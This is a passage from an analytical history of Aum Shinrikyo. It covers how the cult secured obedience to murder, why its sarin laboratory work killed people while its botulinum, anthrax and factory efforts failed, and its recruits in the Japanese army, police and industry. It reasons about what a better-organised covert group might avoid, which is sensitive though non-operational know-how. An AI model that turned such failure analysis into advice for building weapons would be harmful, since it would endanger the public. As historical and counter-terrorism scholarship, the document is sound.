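Nakagawa had been a renunciate for about two months when Asahara chose him to kill Sakamoto. He said he felt elated. He took the order as a sign that Asahara had recognized his spiritual progress, and thought he had risen above ordinary morality, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project.

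The elation did not last. The murders made Nakagawa nervous and depressed, he told Danzig and colleagues about twenty years later. Murai reported his condition to Asahara, who ordered him into solitary confinement in a cell barely big enough to lie down in. For a month a screen played videos of Asahara's sermons 24 hours a day, and Nakagawa saw nobody except the two people who brought his food. By the end, he said, he was mentally stable. When the researchers asked whether this had been an effective treatment, he answered that it had built his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said, "Unfortunately, no."

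Nakagawa was willing to kill before he entered the cell and had already taken part in three murders, so the cell does not explain his willingness. He had also given up his career and committed a crime punishable by death. Asahara's teaching let him see that crime as something other than murder, which gave him a strong motive to believe the sermons, however often he heard them.

Nakagawa recalled that Hashimoto was also deeply depressed, and that Asahara responded by embracing him. In Nakagawa's opinion, Asahara could control Hashimoto's mind this way. If an embrace had roughly the same effect on Hashimoto as a month of isolation in a cell had on the other man, their existing attachment to Asahara probably mattered more than the method.

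### Drugs, electric shocks and lost sleep

Renunciates worked long hours on very little sleep and heard no news from outside, according to *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), by a journalist who attended many of the trials. The more extreme methods came later, and *The "Mind Control Fantasy" in Japan After Aum Shinrikyo* (Ota, 2025) dates most of them to 1993 and 1994. Followers listened over and over to tapes of Asahara. Aum became convinced that spies had infiltrated it, and used lie detectors and sedatives to question members. It also gave members LSD and stimulants, locked them up alone and made them listen to sermons.

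Maeda (1998) reports in *Famed doctor was blinded by loyalty to Asahara* that Ikuo Hayashi, the heart surgeon, invented the drug interrogations and a procedure that used drugs and electric shocks to remove a follower's unpleasant memories of Aum. When Asahara ordered him to find a way to erase memories, Hayashi replied that even the CIA had failed, and Asahara told him he was naive. Hayashi had read about MK-Ultra, the agency's Cold War program of mind-control experiments.

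Ota argues that Aum also failed to control minds. His main example is Kiyoshi Kariya, whom members kidnapped in February 1995 to make him reveal where his sister, a follower, was hiding. Aum's doctors gave him an overdose, and he died. Ota reasons that if Aum had been able to control minds, it would not have needed so many murders. Ota is convincing about the drugs and the shocks, which injured many followers. But Kariya was an outsider under interrogation, so his death is weak evidence of what isolation and sermons did to people who already believed.

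In any case, these experiments began about four years too late to explain how the inner circle started to kill.

Coercion made at least one member obey without believing. A woman who had helped to make sarin told the Yomiuri Shimbun (*Day of Judgment / Ex-Aum members' reflections provide insight into guru's mind*) that she had known what she was making. She became suspicious when Asahara claimed that Aum itself was threatened with a poison gas attack, and she gradually lost faith in him. She stayed because Aum brought runaways back, locked them in a room and put them through harsh training.

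Other people left and then returned without anyone forcing them. The journalist who covered the trials writes that several former members rejoined because they could not overcome the fear of hell they had learned in Aum.

Members could also stay attached to Asahara after he no longer controlled them. Lifton told the writer Lawrence Shainberg about former members who called Asahara a criminal and then wondered whether he had been their guru in an earlier life. Many of them missed the intense energy they had felt in Aum. By this time they had no captor to please, so it is hard to explain their feelings by fear alone.

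### Escapes and captures

The 1990 election campaign was Aum's clearest failure of control, because many of the renunciates who went out to campaign did not come back. Aum's control therefore depended heavily on isolation, at least for these members.

Okazaki, one of the most deeply implicated people in Aum, left around the same time. He took about $1.5 million with him, then bargained with Asahara for part of the money in return for his silence. His crimes had given him leverage over Asahara rather than binding him to Aum. A confession would have ruined Asahara, though it would also have exposed Okazaki to the death penalty. He partly confessed before his arrest, but the court did not treat this as grounds for leniency and sentenced him to death, according to The Japan Times' *Court rulings in Aum trial set precedents in '98* (1998).

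Unlike the scientists, Okazaki had no career to go back to. The Japan Times' *Okazaki calls demand for death unfair* (1998) describes him as a technical high school graduate who had never held a job for long before he met Asahara. Having nothing else therefore does not fully explain why people stayed.

In the following years, Aum's senior members hunted down people who ran away. They believed that living in the outside world would condemn a person to ages in hell, so they saw kidnapping a runaway as a rescue.

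In January 1994 Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist who had left Aum, came back to get a sick woman out of one of its facilities. Her son, also a member, helped him. Followers caught them, and Asahara ordered the son to kill Ochida. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, senior followers held Ochida down while the son strangled him with a rope. Lifton writes that Asahara had made it clear the son would die if he refused. Devotion is a poor explanation for what the son did, because he had just tried to take his mother away from Aum. The killing also left him, like the others involved, with a murder to hide.

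### Obedience, fear, belief and the divided self

Aum's rules forbade killing unless Asahara authorized it. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* points out that four of the five men who released sarin on the subway had never committed murder before. Step-by-step involvement in killing may explain how the inner circle of 1989 came to kill, but it cannot explain how these four did.

But they had spent years learning to obey. Aum treated doubt as a sign of poor spiritual progress, so members first hid their doubts and then tried to stop having them. Hashimoto once nearly drowned while testing a submarine that Aum had made from steel drums. Whenever something this ridiculous happened, he began to doubt Asahara, then told himself that Asahara knew it was ridiculous and was testing him. Someone who reasons this way can treat any evidence against his leader as another reason to obey.

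Hayashi's account of the subway attack is the best evidence that converts killed out of obedience. He reportedly told police that he looked at the commuters on the train and thought that, as a doctor, he was supposed to save lives. He hesitated several times and considered stopping. Although Asahara was not there to watch him, Hayashi felt he could not go against orders, according to the Associated Press' *Cult Doctor Reportedly Tells of His Part in Subway Attack*.

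Hayashi also told the court that he was afraid. Followers who opposed Asahara could expect him to ignore them and deny them religious training. They then faced the threat of hell. Once they had taken part in a killing, they realized that they could be the next victim. Only the last threat would frighten someone who did not believe in Asahara.

Lawyers for Yasuo Hayashi, another subway attacker (no relation to Ikuo Hayashi), argued that he had acted under threat of death. The judge accepted that Hayashi may have feared Asahara but rejected the defense, according to a news report on the Federation of American Scientists site (2000).

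Ikuo Hayashi's behavior after his arrest suggests that his belief was sincere. The Japan Times reported from his trial that, in police custody in April 1995, he considered suicide to show that he still believed in Aum's doctrine. Fear of Aum's killers does not explain this well, because they could no longer easily reach him. He later testified for another defendant that it had been frightening to doubt Asahara's words, and that it is extremely hard to oppose someone you believe in from the bottom of your heart, the newspaper reported. This testimony, his thoughts of suicide and Nakagawa's elation suggest that the doctors in the inner circle acted more from belief than from fear. Fear better explains the actions of the sarin worker who had lost her faith and the son who killed Ochida.

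Okazaki's lawyers argued on appeal that he had been under mind control, but the Japanese court replied that he had believed Asahara's doctrine and "independently decided to follow his orders", according to BBC News. The ruling held him legally responsible, but he could still have acted under heavy pressure. Researchers disagree about whether brainwashing exists at all.

Lifton compared Aum's doctors with the Nazi doctors he had studied. Many of those men were good husbands and fathers at home and sent prisoners to the gas chambers at work. He called this "doubling". According to Walter Debold's review of Lifton's book (2001), one part of the self disowns another, and the part that worked at Auschwitz had its own standard of good. Hayashi's behavior on the train comes closest to doubling, since he thought of himself as a doctor and then punctured the bag. Even so, his two selves were not very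 separate if his conscience as a doctor troubled him just before he released the gas.

Doubling fits Nakagawa less well. As a renunciate, he had given up having a normal family to go home to at the end of the day. He also seems to have believed the murder fulfilled his religious calling, rather than seeing it as the act of a separate part of himself. Lifton's description of merging with the guru, which he gave to Shainberg, suits him better. Disciples tried to dissolve their own selves into Asahara's, and in return they shared his sense of being above everyone else. Hayashi similarly told the court that in becoming a killer he had given up the ability to think for himself.

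## What the scientists produced, and why their expertise fell short

Asahara got much less from his scientists than he asked for. Seiichi Endo, the virologist, ran a biological program that began in 1990 and is not known to have harmed anyone. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist, started on nerve agents in 1993, and by June 1994 Aum had killed people with sarin. Aum also built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never made any.

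Money does not explain why Aum's chemical program killed people and its biological program did not. Bleek writes that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. He does not say how much went to each program, but about 100 members built and ran the sarin factory, so the chemical work probably cost more. The biological program was smaller, but it still had Endo, the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa and the physicist Kenichi Hirose. It also had more time. Endo's group worked on and off from 1990 until at least 1993, while the chemists needed at most eighteen months to produce a nerve agent that killed people.

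### Botulinum and anthrax

Asahara got the idea for his first biological weapon from a disciple. In the autumn of 1989, after deciding to kill the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, he asked his disciples what the most powerful poison was, and one of them said botulinum, a toxin that certain bacteria make. The killers did not use it on Sakamoto, but after the election defeat of February 1990, Asahara ordered his followers to obtain it.

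Aum's scientists made about 450 metric tons of a liquid meant to be poisonous, according to Danzig and colleagues. Aum tested it on mice, which stayed healthy. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1990 Aum released the liquid near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves during the attacks. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had the right bacteria.

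Aum dismantled its weapons facilities late that year. In 1992 it started again, this time with a different bacterium, the one that causes anthrax. Bleek attributes the restart to Asahara's whims rather than to any outside event. In the summer of 1993, Aum twice released its anthrax material over a residential neighborhood. Residents complained of the smell, and some birds and pets may have died. Several members inhaled the material and reported no ill effects.

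Aum may have got this material from a technical insider, but the bacteria were of a harmless kind. Danzig and colleagues suspect that Endo got it from a contact at the agricultural university where he had once studied, and a later analysis of police samples found that they closely matched bacteria the university held. Two senior members said that Aum knew the bacteria were harmless and hoped to make them dangerous, but Bleek thinks this was almost certainly beyond its abilities.

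In 1993 Aum also went back to botulinum and used it against individuals and a subway station, again without result. Prosecutors never charged anyone over the anthrax releases, so no court had to work out why the releases had failed. The attorney's summary that ICSA published gives that failure as the only reason no one was charged.

Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort on biological weapons when other weapons would work better. His reasoning was paranoid, but his conclusion was close to one that some researchers share. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a group with Aum's money, dedicated staff and motivation could fail only if the task was harder than people often alleged.

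### Sarin from the laboratory, none from the factory

Aum was also building a chemical weapons plant in 1990, but dismantled it along with the biological facilities before it had produced anything of note. The work that led to the killings began three years later, with Tsuchiya in the laboratory.

Sarin was the only agent that Aum made in quantities large enough to attack a crowd. According to Bleek, the group also made small amounts of several other poisons and tried to assassinate people with some of them. Japan's Ministry of Justice records that in December 1994 Aum's members used the nerve agent VX to poison a man who had sheltered a former follower, and ten days later murdered another man with it. Bleek is therefore wrong, at least about VX, to say that the assassination attempts were "consistently without success".

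Tsuchiya had little say in how Aum used what he made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Still on Alert in Wake of Guru’s Arrest*, two Japanese newspapers reported in May 1995 that he had confessed to making the sarin for the Matsumoto attack on the orders of Hideo Murai, who allegedly told him, "Let's test it out in Matsumoto". Murai, who was stabbed to death in April, could not dispute this. But the account fits how Aum generally worked, with Asahara's orders passing through a few senior disciples to the people in the laboratory.

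Asahara wanted far more sarin than a laboratory could supply. The factory, in a building called Satyan 7, was supposed to make it. Members built the plant in a hurry. It leaked, and in July 1994, a few weeks after the Matsumoto attack, it had a serious accident. Aum stopped work there in December.

Aum's sarin plant never produced any sarin, as Danzig and colleagues concluded when they corrected their first edition. Aum made its considerable amounts of sarin in the laboratory. Japanese legal accounts describe the "operation" of the plant between November 1993 and December 1994, but the charge was preparing to commit murder, which prosecutors could prove without showing that the plant had produced sarin.

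Aum needed only a trained chemist with a laboratory to kill people in two cities, but even with around 100 workers, an industrial building and plenty of money, it could not produce the quantities that might have killed thousands. Nakagawa thought Aum was only a few years away from mass production. He was a doctor rather than a chemical engineer, so his estimate is weak evidence on its own, but nobody can rule it out.

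### Trusted believers in technical jobs

Aum filled technical jobs with trusted followers, so few of them had trained for the work. Endo had studied viruses, which reproduce only inside living cells, but Aum's biological weapons depended on bacteria, which grow independently and which a virologist may rarely have to handle. Hirose, who took charge of producing botulinum under Endo, had trained in physics, which involved no practice in growing living things.

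The same policy happened to produce a good match in Tsuchiya's case, although Aum had not recruited him for his chemistry. If he had studied botany, Aum might well have given the job to somebody like Hirose.

A company whose virologist faced a bacterial problem could hire or consult a bacteriologist, but Aum could not do so without revealing its plans to an outsider. It did approach Russian weapons engineers in 1994, without success. Aum avoided the usual legitimate suppliers of biological material because it feared that the police could trace an order after an attack.

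Without outside advice, Aum could not settle basic questions. When the biological attacks failed, Endo blamed the equipment that released the material, and others in the program blamed the bacteria. A competent outsider could probably have told them who was right. People still disagree about the cause. In the summary for ICSA, the attorney says that the equipment ruined the anthrax, while Bleek thinks the anthrax was never dangerous. Endo's side of the argument is known mostly through his colleagues.

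Secrecy also restricted what people inside Aum could tell one another. Members of the inner circle even did the driving for the attacks. Bleek thinks that many of the ordinary followers who staffed the weapons facilities did not know what they were for, though at least one sarin worker did, as she later told the Yomiuri Shimbun. A worker who thinks he is making something harmless is less likely to notice a dangerous fault or to understand why it matters.

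Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) argues that intangible factors held back small programs, including Aum's and South Africa's, as well as larger ones. Covert programs suffer more because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading among the people who need it.

Aum's secrecy did keep the police from getting a clear picture of what it was doing, even though its members worked on weapons for five years and attacked Tokyo with biological agents in 1990. A more open program would have had better advice but a much greater risk of an informer. Aum had already murdered Shuji Taguchi because he might talk, so Asahara is unlikely to have accepted that risk.

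### Religious rank and impatience

Endo kept his program going through repeated failures, and Danzig and colleagues attribute this largely to his standing in the movement. That standing was based on religion and fundraising, so it gave Asahara no evidence that Endo could grow bacteria. At an ordinary institute, a scientist who had produced 450 tons of harmless liquid would have struggled to get more funding.

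In the spring of 1994 Tsuchiya, a chemist, was still a quiet junior member with almost no power. That April he objected to a chemical method that Nakagawa, a physician, had suggested. Murai, a physicist, overruled him and rebuked him harshly. Tsuchiya put the rebuke down to his low standing.

Only Tsuchiya comes off well in the story, and Murai died before the researchers could ask him about it. Their argument holds even if the story is inexact, because Aum's treatment of doubt would have produced incidents like this anyway. Suppressing doubts had made members more willing to carry out a murder, but it also made them worse at developing weapons, because development depends on people saying when something has not worked.

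Senior disciples had a further reason to keep quiet about failure. According to CNAS, they often exaggerated the progress of their favorite projects to please Asahara. He could not easily check what they told him because he had no scientific training and very little sight. The people best placed to correct a false report were usually rivals of the disciple who made it, and he could dismiss their criticism as jealousy.

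Asahara made matters worse by demanding immediate attacks and setting impossible production targets. Danzig and colleagues blame these demands for accidents and failures in both programs. Much of their evidence comes from the men who received the orders, who would naturally prefer to blame the deadline. But the factory's record also shows the haste, since a serious accident happened there within about eight months of the start of work.

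He also spread his followers' efforts across too many projects. Aum's members dreamed of plasma guns that could turn a human body to atoms, and of mirrors miles across that would orbit the Earth and reflect sunlight onto it. Several went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. Aum also bought land in Australia, where it intended to look for uranium for a nuclear weapon. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span and little patience for technical difficulties.

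The journalist Shoko Egawa, who reported on Aum before its crimes were widely known, goes further. In The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003), she argues that the crimes came from one man's impulses rather than a concerted quest for power. Yoshihiro Inoue, a senior disciple, had testified in 1997 that Asahara meant to take control of the world, partly by releasing sarin in Japan and the United States. Egawa's view explains the sudden changes of project better than Inoue's does, but it is weaker at explaining why Aum kept returning to the same few weapons. Perhaps Asahara wanted a catastrophe throughout but was impulsive about how to cause it.

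### Was biology harder, or was Aum careless?

Secrecy, rank and impatience affected both the biological and chemical programs, so they cannot fully explain why only the chemical program killed anyone. Danzig and colleagues think that much of the difference lies in tacit knowledge. Growing bacteria requires a great deal of it, and they compare acquiring it to learning a sport or a language, which no one can do by reading alone. When he presented the findings, Danzig said that in chemistry an appropriately trained person can "follow the recipe". His team also noted that Aum's chemists had a separate advantage, because commercial suppliers sold much of what they needed.

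Learning by doing also requires finding out whether an attempt worked. Aum never knew for certain how effective its biological material was, so Endo's group could repeat a mistake for months without noticing it. The chemists knew after the Matsumoto attack, if not before, that their sarin was lethal.

The researchers turned this into a rule of thumb, which Fox News' *Study* quotes from the 2011 edition: makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's biologists had years but never produced a weapon, and its chemists never got their factory to work. The ranking may still be right, but the times look short for any group that has to work in secret and can only use people who believe in its leader.

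Comparing Aum's chemical and biological work cannot separate the difficulty of biology from the choice of Endo, because the group had one chemist working in his own field and one biologist working outside his. If Aum had converted a good bacteriologist and asked a physicist to make nerve agents, the results might have been closer, or even reversed.

The factory also suggests that chemistry takes more than following instructions. Tsuchiya could make sarin on a small scale, but this did not give anyone at Satyan 7 the skill to build and run an industrial plant. Chemical engineers learn much of that skill on the job, and Aum's builders seem to have learned it by dealing with leaks at the plant. Tacit knowledge probably mattered in both the chemical and biological programs, but only the chemists had enough of it to kill people.

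Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge was important but warns against taking too much comfort from this. He thinks Aum's troubles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the weapons, and that a later group might be less inept. Many of the mistakes do look avoidable. A better-run group would have taken healthy mice as a reason to stop, and would have listened to its chemist.

But Bleek also gives the best reason to doubt that competence alone would have been enough. He calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that Aum had more than enough problems to cause it. If Aum had obtained dangerous bacteria, it would probably have struggled to grow them. If it had grown them, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its crude methods would still have made few other people ill. Fixing one or two of these problems would not have given Aum a working weapon.

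Some of Aum's mistakes would also have been hard to avoid in a group of its kind. It could have promoted people for skill instead of devotion, but their devotion made them willing to do the work. Outside experts would have caught many of its errors, but they might also have reported it to the police. A small group that already had the right specialists, and whose leader let them argue with him, could avoid many of these problems. Aum's failures are therefore better evidence about movements built around a guru than about terrorists in general.

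### Police pressure and persistence

The Japanese police did little to stop Aum, but they disrupted its weapons work several times. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a purchase of land. The police knew nothing of Aum's weapons work, including the chemical weapons plant it was building on the site. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological program did not restart until 1992, a delay of more than a year.

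In 1993 the smell from the anthrax release brought police to Aum's building. They took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. The visit still made Aum end the release. Later, the group feared a search, so it disguised its sarin plant and then dismantled it. At the launch of his report, Danzig concluded that "paranoia is an important disruptive factor" in programs like these. His report nonetheless calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax".

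In April 1994, lawyers working against Aum told the police in Kanagawa, a prefecture next to Tokyo, that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. The police did not put Aum under surveillance, and the Matsumoto attack followed in June. Regional forces also shared information poorly, which further delayed a full investigation.

The evidence that police activity made Aum stop comes mainly from its own members, who might have preferred to blame the police for delays that had other causes. The factory, for example, was in trouble long before anyone disguised it. But the dismantling in 1990 is hard to explain except by fear of discovery, because Aum was still building the plant when it took it down.

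Aum suspended its programs several times but always returned to them, and Danzig found this persistence striking. He compared groups like Aum to people playing Russian roulette, who look ridiculous until they reach the loaded chamber. His report argues that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that their errors put them at risk of discovery. Bleek takes failed attacks as a warning of later ones and suggests that the police should respond firmly to a group's smaller crimes. Aum's history supports him, because the group had committed several murders and frauds before it made any sarin.

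However, the threat of a raid in March 1995 also prompted Aum to attack the subway before it had fully prepared. A later attack might have been much worse, so the pressure may still have saved lives. But Aum had learned of the planned raid while it still had its chemists and some time to act, and a sudden search would have deprived it of both. In *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), Takashi Kakimi, who headed the criminal affairs bureau of the National Police Agency, told The Asahi Shimbun that he felt responsible for the "indecision" that had let Aum strike first.

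## Aum's recruits in the army, police and industry

Soldiers who belonged to Aum warned it that the police were about to raid its buildings in March 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Unlike Aum's scientists, these soldiers had kept their jobs. Aum also had members in the police and in large companies. Such members could let someone into a building or repeat what they heard at work, even if they knew no science.

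Aum's religion limited how many of its most devoted members could do this, because renunciates gave up their jobs and the access that came with them. Five years after Hirose turned down a job at NEC at Asahara's request, Aum members broke into one of the company's laboratories to look for information about lasers. Hirose might never have worked near that laboratory, but Asahara does not seem to have considered how useful a follower inside the company could be.

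When Shoko Asahara reorganized Aum into ministries in June 1994, he put Yoshihiro Inoue, who was about 24, in charge of intelligence. Senate staff linked Inoue to most of Aum's major burglaries of defense contractors and to its recruitment in the armed forces.

### Soldiers and police officers

According to the judgment that sentenced Asahara to death in 2004, published by the Courts of Japan, he met a group of followers in a hotel in Chiba, near Tokyo, at the end of February 1994. He told them to study soldiers' attitudes so that Aum could win over the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces. He also gave them a month to study what was wrong with modern Japan, to prepare for building an ideal society once Tokyo was in ruins.

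According to the Senate staff, Aum wanted soldiers as "combat troops", as instructors and as sources of information about the government. It obtained lists of hundreds of soldiers and tried to recruit them. The police discovered this when they arrested a follower who had such a list. Aum gave priority to the First Airborne Brigade, an elite paratroop unit, and the staff found evidence that it had wiretapped the home of the brigade's commander.

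It is unclear how many soldiers joined. Former members told the staff that Aum had recruited about 100, of whom 60 had already left the forces. The armed forces admitted to only 20, including former soldiers, and the staff thought the real number was somewhat higher. The forces had an obvious reason to keep the count low. The former members had less reason to mislead anyone, but Aum, which was secretive, is unlikely to have told them the exact number. Even if they were right, only about 40 were still serving. The other 60 could teach people to shoot but no longer had access to anything secret.

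Former members told the Senate staff that three brothers, all serving soldiers, had taught about 200 followers to shoot at a training camp in Japan, in groups of 50. Aum told the trainees that they were preparing to act in a war film. The former members also remembered seeing at least 50 Russian AK-74 military rifles.

The court described military training by Aum on a much smaller scale. In March 1994 Asahara told followers in Okinawa that from then on there was only terrorism. He left about a dozen renunciates there for a training camp under Tomomitsu Niimi, choosing men who had been soldiers or knew martial arts. In early April about ten of them flew to Russia and spent a few days firing automatic rifles at a military facility. Asahara was furious when he learned from a video how lightly they had taken it. He told them they were going to die for the cause and that he would kill anyone who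 left Aum. Then he sent those who were good at raising donations back to their branches, and the rest to another camp.

The judges had to establish only the facts relevant to the charges against Asahara, so they could have left out a larger camp. But the 50 rifles are hard to believe, because according to the Courts of Japan, Aum planned to make about 1,000 copies of the AK-74 and had completed one by 1 January 1995. The rifles at the camp may have been imports or replicas, and replicas would have suited the story about a film.

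The evidence about the police is thinner. Former members remembered at least two serving officers who belonged to Aum, a sergeant and an assistant inspector. They also said that Aum wanted to recruit people in the prime minister's office who could see government statistics, but the Senate staff did not know whether it had succeeded.

On 27 November 1994 Aum members burgled a Tokyo police office to steal driver's license data. The Senate staff say that soldiers helped, but do not connect the two police officers to the burglary. Aum's members in the police probably could not or would not get these routine records, since the group resorted to breaking in. License records contain home addresses, which would have been useful to a group that hunted down runaways and attacked its critics, but the staff do not say what Aum did with the data.

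### Break-ins at NEC and Mitsubishi

In November 1994, Aum members broke into the NEC laboratory in Sagamihara, south-west of Tokyo. One of them left his portable computer and floppy disks behind. The police traced and arrested a man who allegedly worked for Inoue's ministry. They found that he had sketches and maps of the insides of six major electronics firms, and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for large electronics and chemical companies.

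This is the main evidence that Aum had many people in Japanese industry, but it is limited. The police suspected that sympathizers inside the six firms had supplied the sketches, but the Senate staff do not say that anyone proved it. A list of names also does not show that the people on it had done anything. Most of Aum's members in Japan were lay followers with ordinary jobs, and some were bound to work for electronics companies. Inoue may have seen them as potential spies without asking them for anything.

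It is also unclear when the police obtained the list. The Senate staff date the arrests for the NEC burglary to November 1994, which would mean the police had the names of dozens of Aum's members in industry about four months before the subway attack. But the staff also date the arrests for the Mitsubishi break-in to the end of December, and a newspaper reported those arrests only in late May 1995.

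The Mitsubishi case is the clearest example of an employee helping Aum from inside a company. On 28 December 1994, Aum members got into a Hiroshima research center owned by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which builds tanks, warships and fighter aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pair Tied to Cult Arrested for Allegedly Seeking Secrets* (1995) reported that police arrested a senior researcher at the center and a 27-year-old paratroop sergeant for trespassing there. According to news accounts, the researcher sneaked the sergeant in, and the sergeant used a portable computer to try to copy weapons secrets from the company's machines. The army dismissed the sergeant shortly before his arrest.

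Mitsubishi acknowledged that someone had taken material but denied that it concerned defense, and said it kept no military secrets at the center. A company that sells weapons to the government has reason to play down such a theft. Nobody seems sure what Aum wanted. The Senate staff write in one place that it was after documents on tanks and artillery, and in another that it was after laser research. Laser research is more plausible, because Aum had just burgled NEC's laser laboratory and had no realistic way to build a tank.

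In March 1995 the police confiscated documents on laser technology from a follower, including a blueprint for a laser gun. Aum already had some kind of laser device by then. According to Sugiuchi's (2014) digest of press coverage for Japan's Religious Information Research Center, the man who led the kidnapping of Kiyoshi Kariya testified at the trial of Makoto Hirata, a former senior member, that he had asked Hirata to fire a laser gun as a distraction. Nothing connects this device to the stolen data, and it fell far short of the weapons Asahara imagined.

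The two break-ins suggest how much an insider could help. The burglar at NEC left evidence that led the police to him. The pair at Mitsubishi had a researcher to get them in, and the police did not arrest them until almost five months later. By then the police had Asahara and dozens of his followers in custody and could have learned about the break-in from them.

### The warning in March 1995

Information was probably the most damaging thing the soldiers gave Aum. The Senate staff reviewed documents indicating that members of the armed forces had told Aum about the coming police raid, and concluded that Aum attacked the subway because of this warning. In the staff's account, the police had planned the raid for 20 March and had to postpone it when Aum attacked that morning.

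In an account published by Japan's Cabinet Office, a former instructor at the army's chemical school describes how soldiers could have known that a police raid was coming. He came home late on Friday 17 March to a telephone message telling him to report for work the next day. At the school he found his colleagues preparing emergency training in protection against nerve agents, with 400 masks and protective suits. When the trainees arrived at an army base on the morning of 19 March, he was astonished to see that they were riot police. Afterwards, the instructors whispered to one another that the police must be about to carry out a raid connected with sarin.

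A soldier could have warned Aum without seeing a secret plan, because anyone who had watched the preparations could have made the same guess. However, the instructor does not say that anyone passed it on, and the training on 19 March came too late to have been the first warning. According to the Senate staff, Aum made the sarin for the subway that same day, so Asahara had probably already decided to attack. If soldiers gave the first warning, they must have noticed the preparations on 18 March or heard about the raid earlier.

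His account also gives some reason to doubt that the police had planned the raid for 20 March. That day was a Monday between a weekend and a public holiday, and many of the instructors who had trained the riot police took it off. The police may not have told them the date, but the army's specialists would probably have been on call if officers had been about to enter a suspected sarin factory that morning. The raid took place on 22 March. If that was the planned date all along, the soldiers' warning gave Aum more time than the Senate staff believed, and the attack did not delay the police.

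Aum had been expecting a raid for months. On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun published a scoop that alarmed both Aum and the police. Asahara ordered Nakagawa to get rid of everything connected with sarin, which took until about the end of February. Nakagawa recalled that he had expected the press to find out eventually, but not so soon, and that he did not sleep for the first three days of the work. Meanwhile, the police argued over whether to move at once. They had six cases that might justify a search, but they doubted that these gave them legal grounds to search all of Aum's buildings, and they were more hesitant because Aum was a religious corporation.

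Aum therefore had reason to expect a raid without any warning from soldiers, who could only have added that it was close. The timing mattered because Aum had destroyed its stock of sarin and had to make more in a hurry. Without a warning, Asahara might have waited until the police arrived. But he could also have guessed that time was short from the newspapers, or from the reaction to Kariya's kidnapping on 28 February. The leak probably helped to set the date of the attack, but the evidence for the leak is still largely documents that the Senate staff described but did not quote.

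The staff also report that soldiers helped Aum to firebomb its own Tokyo headquarters on 18 March, to win public sympathy. Hirata's trial in 2014 confirmed that Aum had staged the attack, and he admitted his part in it. But Sugiuchi dates it to 19 March, just after Aum bombed the former apartment building of a scholar who had spoken well of the group. Prosecutors argued that Aum meant both attacks to distract attention from its plans for the subway. The court convicted Hirata but found no conclusive proof of that motive. Sugiuchi does not mention any soldiers, so their part in the firebombing rests on the Senate staff's account.

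### Russia

Aum had more contact in Russia than in Japan with people who knew about weapons. It broadcast on Russian radio and television, and used a Russian radio station to reach listeners in Japan. Its senior partner in a joint university in Moscow was Oleg Lobov, a leading figure in Russia's Security Council and a confidant of President Boris Yeltsin. Fumihiro Joyu, who ran the Russian branch, allegedly paid well-placed officials as much as $12 million, which helped Aum get offices and dormitories. The alleged payments are not a court finding, but the judges in Asahara's case noted that his visits had given Aum ties to important people in the Russian government.

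Asahara used these ties to look for weapons. In February 1993 he sent Murai and three other members of Aum's science team to Russia to gather information about arms that Aum could make itself. They spent two and a half weeks visiting military sites, universities and research institutes, where they heard lectures about guns and rockets. They also obtained one AK-74 and brought most of its parts home. Two of them returned in May and spent more than three weeks studying how to manufacture rifles and ammunition. Aum finished only one rifle, more than a year and a half later, so either the lectures were not very useful or Aum applied them badly.

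Aum had more success buying military training. The Senate staff found a brochure for a September 1994 shooting tour from a travel agency that Aum secretly owned. The brochure promised former Russian special forces soldiers as instructors. The staff could not confirm that the tour took place, but according to the Courts of Japan, a second group of followers trained with many kinds of weapons in Russia late that month.

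Members also went to Moscow to interview Nikolay Basov, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had helped to develop the laser. Aum's brochures carried photographs that supposedly showed him with Asahara. Aum liked to be seen with famous people, so the photographs are poor evidence that Basov told its members anything that wasn't already public.

Aum needed help most in the autumn of 1994, when its sarin factory had stopped working after an accident. It tried to recruit Russian engineers who had worked on chemical weapons, but failed. The reason is not known, though Aum could presumably have afforded to pay them well. Perhaps the engineers distrusted a foreign religious group or feared their own security services. The nature of the work may also have put them off, because anyone who had made nerve agents would know what the factory was for. By contrast, a shooting instructor could tell himself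 that he was entertaining tourists, and a professor could give a lecture without asking why his guests wanted to hear it.

Aum's tens of thousands of Russian followers did not solve this problem either, because Aum gained followers there through broadcasts to the general public, few of whom would have had experience of making chemical weapons. Russia later outlawed Aum, and its membership there fell sharply.

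### What the insiders were worth

Much less is known about why these people helped Aum than about why its chemists did. The paratroop sergeant and the Mitsubishi researcher appear in the record mainly as names in arrest reports. They may have been as devoted as Nakagawa, but they may also have known little about what Aum was doing. For example, a soldier could have told a fellow believer about the riot police's gas masks because he feared the police were persecuting his religion, without knowing that Aum had sarin.

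Inoue knew more than almost anyone about how Aum used these recruits, but he was an unreliable witness. At Hirata's trial, the court found that his testimony had changed over time and was exaggerated in places. His own role in Aum was also disputed. Prosecutors described Inoue, who headed Aum's intelligence ministry, as the ringleader of the subway attack. The Tokyo District Court disagreed in 2000. The judges thought he had provided only logistical support and coordination, and they spared his life (Miyauchi, 2000, *Naivete, limited role save Inoue from death sentence*). A higher court later sentenced him to death.

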